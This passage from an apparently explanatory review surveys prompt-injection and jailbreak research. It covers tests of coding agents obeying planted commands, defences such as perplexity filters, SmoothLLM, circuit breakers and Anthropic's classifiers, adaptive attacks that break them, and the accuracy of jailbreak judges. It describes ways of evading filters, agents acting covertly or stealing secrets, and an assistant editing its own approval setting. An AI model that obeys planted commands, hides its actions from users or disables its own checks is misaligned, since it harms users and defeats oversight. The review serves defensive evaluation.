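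Nakibly and Babo also tested how recent models respond to real planted commands. They gave the 43 attacks to five models acting as the targeted agents, with imitation tools that recorded each requested action without performing it.

| Model | Carried out the command | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
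| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only Luna, the smallest and fastest model, carried out any of the attacks, completing all or part of 19% of them. It followed half of the attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, and the Gemini CLI attack was not one of the four. Developers have an obvious reason to choose a small, fast model for an agent that reads every new bug report, so Luna's result may be the most relevant as well as the weakest.

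The other results are encouraging, but they don't show the larger models are safe. Each attack was tried only once on each model, and nobody had adapted the attacks to these models. Even with no successes in 43 tries, the attacks' true success rate could be several per cent. The test also can't show how much of the resistance came from training a model to rank its sources. In about half of the runs, Opus gave no answer, so it didn't do the legitimate task either.

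Luna complied with eight attacks, but with none when the HTML comments were removed before the model read the text. However, this also removes the hidden comments that many projects use to coordinate their own agents. Such coordination accounted for two thirds of the hidden text for agents that Nakibly and Babo found outside READMEs, while attacks made up only 2%. They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. Sorting by content would be much less reliable. Of 1,019 items that their second AI classifier labelled as attacks, only 32 were real, and it gave 11 other real attacks a different label.

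### Limiting what the assistant can do

Developers can limit the damage a planted command does if a model obeys it. *GitInject* (2026) ran eleven kinds of attack on live, fully automated coding workflows with models from four providers. Restricting the agent's tools blocked the tested attempts to steal data through terminal commands, but it didn't stop attackers from influencing the agent's judgement or running up the owner's bill. Ignoring material from outside contributors blocked their attacks, but it also meant the workflows no longer served those contributors.

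A third measure let the agent give advice but not approve changes. This prevented it from adding malicious code to the project by itself, but attackers could still manipulate its reviews, and a person who trusted a manipulated review could add the code anyway. Nakibly and Babo recommend keeping secrets away from agents that read outsiders' text, and never relying on a model's verdict alone to pass a security check.

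Asking the user to confirm each risky action adds another barrier, but only if the assistant can't remove it. In the Copilot case, the assistant could edit the setting that required approval. The prompt also has to appear for every risky action. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an attack through GitHub's connector for AI assistants in which the user saw no confirmation prompt because the settings already allowed the agent to read the files. *GitInject* can't show how well confirmation works because nobody is present in a fully automated workflow to give it.

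Without a confirmation step, the user may learn of a planted command only from the agent's final reply. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* therefore splits the attack success rate in two:

$$\text{ASR}=\text{CSR}+\text{OSR}$$

The covert success rate (CSR) is the share of attacks that succeed and leave no trace in the agent's final reply. The overt success rate (OSR) is the share that succeed but that the agent reports. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the agent mentions five of them, the covert rate is 15%. When the agent reports what it did, the user can undo an unwanted edit but can't take back a password that the agent has already sent.

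## Defences and what they cost

Restricting an assistant's tools limits what a planted command can do, but it doesn't help when the harm is in the text of the reply. To stop a jailbreak, a developer can change or block the prompt, train the model differently, or check the reply before the user sees it. Xu and colleagues found in their survey that further training is among the most common approaches. It is expensive, and the developer has to repeat it for every model, but it adds very little to the cost of each request. Many other defences leave the model unchanged but need more computing for each request, because they run the model several times or call a second one. Any of these defences can also block harmless requests, which are nearly all of the requests an assistant receives.

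### Filtering out improbable text

A GCG suffix looks like gibberish to a person, and a language model also gives it a very low probability. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x_{1:n})=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The probabilities below are invented.

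| Text | Probabilities of its four tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Random-looking suffix | 0.0001, 0.00002, 0.001, 0.0005 | about 5,600 |
| Valid code | 0.02, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3.2 |

A perplexity filter flags text whose tokens are hard to predict, as they are in a machine-generated suffix. In valid code, brackets, commas and quotation marks are predictable, so a request hidden in a program can score as low as ordinary English. The filter therefore defends against machine-generated strings but does little against code disguises. It might catch Base64, but it might also catch a harmless file or serial number that a user pastes into the chat.

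Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter let all of those requests through by design. It caught every request with a GCG suffix on four models and 99% of them on the fifth. A long stretch of normal text can hide a short suffix by lowering the average perplexity, so a second version scored the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and caught every request with a suffix.

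Both filters flagged many harmless instructions, an average of 6.3% for the first and 8.9% for the second, with rates of up to 16% on one model. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a filter that caught every attack and flagged 9% of harmless prompts would stop about 900 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues concluded that a developer couldn't simply discard flagged prompts but might pass them to another defence.

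They also tried to get past their own filter by adding perplexity to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, nearly all the suffixes passed the first filter, but only about 20% passed the second. With a larger $\alpha$, the search made too little progress on its original goal for the suffixes to help. Ten-token suffixes were the best compromise. They succeeded 52% of the time on average with no filter, and 32% of them passed the second filter. So, at least in 2023, it was hard to use GCG to produce a string that was both effective and fluent.

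### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can have another model paraphrase a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. If the prompt is "Give me a pancake recipe" followed by gibberish, the paraphrase will probably keep the request and leave out the gibberish. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase harmful requests that ended in GCG suffixes, and measured how often three open models complied.

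| Model | With suffix | With suffix, then paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with most harmful requests even without the suffix, so paraphrasing made little difference. Its compliance fell slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful request. This is an extra benefit of the method, since the attacker has to get past two models.

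Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco, perhaps partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. An attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights can also attack that model directly. In a single demonstration, GCG found an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, used as the paraphraser, return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. This would be much harder if the developer kept the paraphraser secret.

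Re-tokenising is a milder change that splits some tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the exact sequence of tokens that the search found. With the best setting, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, while on Falcon it rose from 70% to 78%. The models' scores on harmless instructions fell by four to seven percentage points.

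Re-tokenising also made Vicuna less likely to refuse plain harmful requests. It complied with 6% of them normally and 11% when their tokens were split. This looks like a small case of mismatched generalisation, because the safety training presumably used text with normal tokens. Jain and colleagues suggest splitting tokens during training too, so that the model learns to refuse both versions.

### Random changes with a vote

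The effect of a GCG suffix depends on its exact characters, and randomly changing about a tenth of them can cut its success rate below 1%. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence on this. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a few characters in each and runs the model on every copy. A judge then marks each reply as harmful or not, and the user receives a reply from the larger group.

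If $\alpha$ now stands for the chance that a changed copy no longer works as an attack, the chance that a vote among $N$ copies stops the attack is

$$\Pr(\text{stopped})=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If one randomly changed copy stops the attack 80% of the time ($\alpha=0.8$), a vote among seven copies stops it 97% of the time. But voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so when $\alpha=0.3$, seven copies stop the attack only 13% of the time, compared with 30% for one copy. The method therefore works best on attacks that break easily, and can do worse than a single random change on more robust ones.

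GCG suffixes break easily. With a vote across more than six copies, the suffixes' success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama-2. Even with two copies, it fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and about 3% on Llama-2. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewords a request to another in readable English. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4.

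With this defence, the developer has to run the model once per copy, and the model has to answer harmless questions with typing errors in them. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues report that a different voting rule avoided the loss on a test of instruction following. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off poor and replaces the random characters with changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

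Robey and colleagues tested an attack aimed at their defence. The vote has no usable gradient, so they made suffixes against a smoother imitation of it, then used them against the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is useful evidence about GCG, but Robey and colleagues were testing their own defence and tried only one kind of attack. A different kind might do better.

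### The same defences against a disguised program

Ren and colleagues tried several of these methods against the version of CodeAttack that stores the request as a stack. They also sent the replies to OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November 2023) | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | CodeLlama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 86% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
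| Moderation tool | 82% | 86% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Random insertions | 82% | 34% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Random replacements | 82% | 52% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Random changes to one stretch | 82% | 40% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Almost nothing helped except the random changes on GPT-4. A program still makes sense after a paraphrase, and a model that reads code well can interpret it despite a few wrong characters. In the voting formula, $\alpha$ is low for this attack.

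The large drops in attack success on GPT-4 probably overstate the protection. The test counted a reply as safe if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", and GPT-4 tends to include such words even in its harmful replies. Blocking every reply that contains them would also block a lot of harmless legal advice.

### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer adds attacks to the training data along with the replies the model should give. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, where a program can make a strong attack in fewer than ten gradient steps, so it can make new ones throughout training. A GCG string can take hours to make, and strings made at the beginning of training soon become out of date because the model changes with every step.

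Jain and colleagues avoided the computation needed to generate GCG strings by training on attack prompts that people had written. They used these prompts in a fifth of the training steps for two models, with a refusal as the correct reply. The more successful run cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but compliance with requests carrying GCG suffixes only fell from 96% to 95%. When they also trained the models away from the harmful replies, the models began repeating words such as "cannot" in answer to almost everything. These results don't show that training on GCG strings would fail, because the researchers didn't try it. Recovery training, which also uses no suffixes, did better when Qi and colleagues tried it.

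Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train a model to disrupt the activations that normally lead to harmful text, so that its output becomes incoherent if it starts to produce any. In principle this should work against both suffixes and disguises, since it depends on what the model is about to write, not how the user asked. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past it on every HarmBench request they tried. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attack prompts, with the defended model's replies as feedback.

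Nasr and colleagues think that circuit breakers and similar methods fail because they train on a fixed set of attacks. In research on images, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search.

Safety training on code and encoded text is an obvious response to mismatched generalisation. Ren and colleagues call for it, but they tested only defences applied after a model has been trained. The evidence that this safety training works is mostly indirect, such as CodeAttack's lower success rate on later models. Broader coverage does help classifiers that detect harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that these generally improved with more ways of rewording, translating and disguising the training examples.

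It is less clear whether the same applies to the chatbot itself, and what the side effects would be. A model that learns to treat unfinished programs as suspicious could annoy programmers. A good experiment would train two copies of a model, only one of them on disguised requests, then compare how often each refuses requests in unfamiliar disguises and ordinary coding requests.

### Checking the reply

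A classifier that reads the chatbot's reply often doesn't have to work out what a disguised request means, whereas one that reads only the request does. If someone hides a request for a pancake recipe in a program and the chatbot fills the program with steps for mixing and frying batter, the reply is plainly a pancake recipe. A GCG suffix changes the model's behaviour but also leaves the answer in readable English. To get past a classifier that reads replies, an attacker needs a prompt that makes the chatbot give a harmful reply that looks harmless to the classifier.

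The classifier still has to be accurate. OpenAI's moderation tool checked the replies to CodeAttack but blocked very few of them, perhaps because the answers were inside code.

The attacker can also ask for the reply in disguise. A simple encoding such as Base64 may not be enough, since a capable classifier can read it. A private code is harder to detect. If the request says that "sand" means flour and "rain" means milk, the reply seems to be about mixing sand and rain, and only someone who has seen the request can tell that it is a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could use disguises of this kind to get past a classifier that read replies alone. They could also get past one that read requests by scattering the pieces of a question through a long, harmless text.

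Disguising both the request and the reply makes the model worse at the task. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions under two such attacks, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker will therefore get some wrong answers, and without expertise may not be able to tell which they are. But the gap between the two results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

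### Anthropic's first classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are a pair of language models that Anthropic trained to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the request, and the other reads the reply. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what is and isn't allowed. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies for each item, and software rewords and disguises them. The classifiers learn from these examples to tell allowed text from forbidden text. The request classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a private code.

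The classifier rescores the reply after every token and stops it if the score gets too high. This lets the chatbot display its answer as it writes, but the classifier has to score unfinished text, and the user has already seen whatever came before the stop.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a prototype, and they offered outside attackers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten dangerous questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 submissions got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Many of the better attempts relied on harmless-sounding paraphrases or on very long answers that scored points with the automatic judge, so some of the harmful information may have been less useful than its score suggested. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary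 traffic, which is too much for commercial use.

The second version was practical to run. On a large set of automated attacks about chemical weapons, including techniques not in the classifiers' training data, the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

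Outside attackers had no chance to attack this second version. The 2025 results therefore show that one system could withstand determined people and that another had overhead low enough for practical use, but not that either system did both.

On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a chatbot with safety training alone. The success rate fell to 2% when Sharma and colleagues added a request classifier, and to 0.5% when they also added a reply classifier, which stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the request classifier had missed. The 14% figure is low because many of the attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the prototype.

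### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues responded to attacks that disguise both sides by having one classifier read the reply together with the request. In the flour and milk example, this classifier would see the code words being defined. They then made the system cheaper in two steps. First, a small classifier read everything and passed only suspicious conversations to a larger one. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per conversation, the larger one costs $c_2$, and the small one passes on a share $s$ of the traffic, the average cost is

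$$\text{cost}=c_1+s\,c_2$$

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore $0.33+0.10=0.43$ of the cost of using the larger classifier for everything. Most of that came from the small classifier, which had to read every conversation.

The second step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's activations. The chatbot has already calculated these, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe passed on 5.5% of the traffic, which reduced the average to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure.

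The probe gives each token a score $z_t$, which is positive if the text looks harmful. To stop one odd word from ending a harmless conversation, the training averages the scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Cunningham and colleagues used a window of $M=16$ tokens. In an invented example with a window of four, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of harm. Scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, or 92%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

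The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. Their mistakes probably differ because the probe uses the internal state of the model writing the answer, while the classifier uses only the text.

The table shows the results of tests by paid attackers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that made the model answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

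| System | Computing cost compared with the older system | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, request and reply read separately | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Reply read together with the request | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

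The reduction in computing is the clearest result. If the older system added about as much to the chatbot's computing as the 2025 version did, the final one would add less than 1%. The paper's fortyfold reduction is relative to the system in the second row of the table, which used the most computing.

The final system refused one request in 2,000 (0.05%), slightly more than the two systems before it. Some of those refusals may have been correct. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a much smaller sample. Cunningham and colleagues' test of an older-style system, which refused 0.073% of requests, is a fairer comparison.

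The final system's gain in security is harder to estimate. At the older system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that reading the request and reply together helps. This comparison is still approximate, because the protected chatbot, the questions and the payments changed between tests. Anthropic also designed the defences, organised the tests and built the automatic judge. The classifiers cover only a few weapons-related subjects, so the results don't measure protection against other requests, such as one for a phishing email.

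### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the defences described here looked good when their designers first tested them. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests using old attacks show little about how well a defence would resist an attack designed for it. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each, such as reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts. For most of the 12, the designers had reported success rates near zero for the attacks they tried.

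| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective string found by search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model's activations | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted commands | Every case tested |
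| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted commands | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three filters for malicious text | Above 90% on each |
| PIGuard | Filter for malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

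These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest were tested against prompt injection. In both cases, blocking one attack doesn't show that a defence will block others. Meta-SecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection but 96% of those designed specifically against it.

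Many of the successful prompts were ordinary, readable English. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based searches, such as GCG, were less reliable than searches that work directly with text. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM therefore offer limited protection, even if they stop every GCG string, because an attacker can switch to readable prompts.

People were still the best attackers. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every one of a selection of the tests. The automated search succeeded on 69% of them. A large group gets many more chances than one program, but popular chatbots also face many attackers.

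Researchers disagree about how powerful an attacker a defence should withstand. Jain and colleagues thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about a defence and has unlimited computing. They argued that a company can keep its filter secret, and that a defence is worth having if it makes each attack need much more computing. They limited their attacker to 513,000 runs of the model, and warned that their results depended on attackers' methods of searching for effective text remaining weak. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They don't think a defence is secure if a few days on rented processors can break it.

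Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different attackers. A perplexity filter can make an attack harder for someone with little time or skill, and Nasr and colleagues also think filters are useful for stopping casual attackers. For a weapons question, where one success could matter a great deal, a developer has to assume a patient attacker. Search methods have also improved since 2023, so the protection that Jain and colleagues attributed to weak searches has probably shrunk.

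Anthropic's tests come closer than most to what Nasr and colleagues ask for, since the attackers in the 2025 programme knew how the system was built and earned money by breaking it. Such tests can still miss weaknesses. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that experts outside the bounty programme had used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, which did not yet include the probe.

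## How success is measured, and how systems in use in 2026 hold up

Large tests of attacks and defences produce far more replies than people can read, so researchers usually use a list of phrases or another model to identify the harmful ones. Both methods misclassify some replies, and changing how researchers judge replies can change which attack looks stronger.

### Phrase lists, judges and people

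The simplest method counts a reply as a success if it doesn't start with a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply that says only "Sure, here is a pancake recipe" and gives no recipe therefore counts as a success, while one that begins "I'm sorry your last batch stuck to the pan" and goes on to a full recipe counts as a refusal. The method is especially unsuitable for GCG, which searches for strings that make the model begin with an affirmative phrase, because such a reply passes the test whether or not the rest of it complies.

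Some studies have measured success with filters for toxic language. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that these filters don't measure whether a jailbreak worked. A dangerous answer can be neutral in tone, and an abusive reply may not answer the request.

Most recent studies use a language model to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Researchers then check its verdicts against human labels, but human labelers need clear rules too. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had people label 600 replies by their substance. A reply that starts with an apology but then gives the harmful details counts as a success, and one that starts with "Sure, here's how" but gives only safe advice does not.

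Even with these rules, the labellers sometimes disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two labellers each called half of the replies harmful, a kappa of 0.80 would mean they agreed on 90% of all the replies.

### Six judges on the same replies

In September 2026, Mu compared six automatic judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. One set has 400 replies from older models, such as Llama-2 and GPT-4, to five attacks, including GCG. The other has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, including CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, and leaves out plain refusals, so it contains more hard-to-judge cases.

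JADES was the most accurate judge. It splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. For a pancake recipe, these might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the cooking, and a reply that only said "Sure" would score zero on all of them. JADES agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, agreed on 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier came third. JailbreakBench, which asks a model for one overall verdict, did noticeably worse on both sets.

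JailbreakBench agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but a judge that rejected every reply would have agreed with them on 78%, because people had labelled only 73 of the 330 replies as successes. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench counted about 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, while JADES counted about 77, of which 10 were wrong. The attack success rate would therefore be 22% according to people, 23% according to JADES and 26% according to JailbreakBench. These rates are close only because each judge also missed some real successes, which partly offset its false ones.

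The errors don't cancel when real successes are rare. If $p$ is the true success rate, $f_+$ the share of failures that a judge wrongly counts as successes, and $f_-$ the share of successes it misses, then the measured rate is

$$m=p\,(1-f_-)+(1-p)\,f_+$$

Suppose an attack works on 2% of requests, and the judge identifies every success but also counts 5.8% of the failures as successes, which was JADES's rate on the first set. The measured success rate is then 7.7%, and about three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. A study of a well-protected model therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a study of a poorly protected one.

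Mu gave five of the judges the same underlying model, so most of the differences come from their methods (HarmBench's classifier is a separate model). JADES and the first set of replies came from the same work, so JADES's lead on the second set is more convincing. All the replies were in English. A judge can also score well overall but be weak on one type of attack. For example, it may assess prose well but miss a recipe inside a program. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, therefore recommends checking judges separately on each family of attacks.

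### What repeated attempts do to a rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. Two papers may therefore report 20% and 67% for the same attack because one allows a single attempt and the other allows five.

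Attempts on the same request are rarely independent, though. If an attack with a 20% success rate always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, five attempts still give 20%. Real attacks usually fall between this case and full independence. CodeMimicry's success rate rose from 75.5% after one attempt to 88.2% after two, whereas independent attempts would have given 94%.

The judge also gets more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful reply has an 87% chance of at least one recorded failure in 100 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) raises this problem about its own jailbreak test. When the attacker gets many attempts, both the model and the judge have to be right every time, so the results become more variable.

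### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to start again for each request. FAR.AI therefore counted how many it could find and recorded what each cost. In July 2026 it tested the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI through the companies' programming interfaces, so the attacks had to get past the companies' filters as well as the models' safety training.

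Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the request itself, some by presenting it as an unfinished document or program. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, and six are follow-up messages. The other 17 transform text or media. They include Base64, ROT13 and look-alike letters, but also translation and pictures of text, so fewer than 17 are true encodings.

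Timm and colleagues tested no machine-generated strings. They left out GCG and every other method that adjusts an attack by repeatedly testing it on the target, because such searches take too much compute to run across so many attacks and requests. Their results therefore cover disguises, role play and similar methods, but not adversarial suffixes. They also used at most one transformation per attack, since models often can't interpret a prompt after several transformations.

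The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried these on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Of the 72 requests in each area, half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half were openly harmful.

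To save money, each attack was first tried on eight requests in each area, and those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more. Attacks that passed this second round were then tried on all 72. An attack counted as universal for a model if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one area. The cost estimates for the two resistant models come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

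| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Roughly one in 16 random combinations was universal on Grok, and one in 56 on Gemini. Finding a universal combination for cyberattacks alone cost about $24 on Grok. The announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every area, but the full report requires success in only one, and most of the attacks from the random search worked in only one. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

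The totals of 448 and 249 also overstate the variety of weaknesses. The expert reused a small set of effective techniques, so many of the successful attacks closely resemble each other. The expert's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed on the same models and in the same areas, which suggests that skill mainly helped to exploit weaknesses that random search could also find.

Strict judging made the 75% threshold harder to reach than it appears. A success needed passing scores from three automatic judges, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Measured against human judgments, the judges wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of real successes. With these error rates, the formula above implies that an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured rate of 75%. This estimate is rough, because the judges may miss fewer successes when an attack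 produces very clear ones. Still, Grok and Gemini probably had more universal jailbreaks than the test recorded.

The judges didn't check whether the answers were correct. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which jailbreaks reduced answer quality less as models improved. In any case, answer quality is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 448 to zero.

Timm and colleagues attribute the two strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including Anthropic's classifiers. This is plausible, since they also found no universal jailbreaks on the same companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI's newer model improved only in biology, where ten of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5.

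### What the UK's testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol

In an earlier test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, attacked GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. According to OpenAI, the institute often needed only hours. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. These jailbreaks didn't seem to make the model less capable.

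The institute had far more access than a customer. It could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. A customer learns only that a message was blocked, but the institute's testers could see what had triggered the block, change that part and try again, much as a GCG search uses the loss to decide which swap to keep.

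The two results fit together largely because FAR.AI used fixed attacks, while the institute used inside information to adapt its attacks to the target. Timing also matters. Before releasing the model on 9 July, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported, and FAR.AI tested the model the following week.

They also meant different things by "universal". FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it produced harmful text on most requests in an area, in a short chat. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process over many exchanges with the model.

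Even without these differences, FAR.AI's finding of zero successful attacks wouldn't rule out a large number of working ones. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, or 300,000 out of 100 million, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The real limit may differ because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over the 23 ways of carrying a request.

Tests of the previous model, GPT-5.5, produced the same two results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that the UK institute found one that bypassed the model's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. So a model can resist published techniques and still be jailbroken by a skilled team. That resistance is still valuable, because most people who try to misuse a chatbot won't have the institute's skills or its knowledge of the filters.

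OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks too, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip. It measured success by how many tasks the model completed on CyberGym, a test of hacking skills. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under the best jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The disguises used against Claude's classifiers had degraded Claude Opus 4's answers far more.

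With its safeguards on, the model at first completed 10% of the tasks under the same jailbreak, and it completed none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But that result covers only a jailbreak OpenAI already knew about, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material, compared with 94.8% of the biological material.

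### Planted commands at the end of 2026

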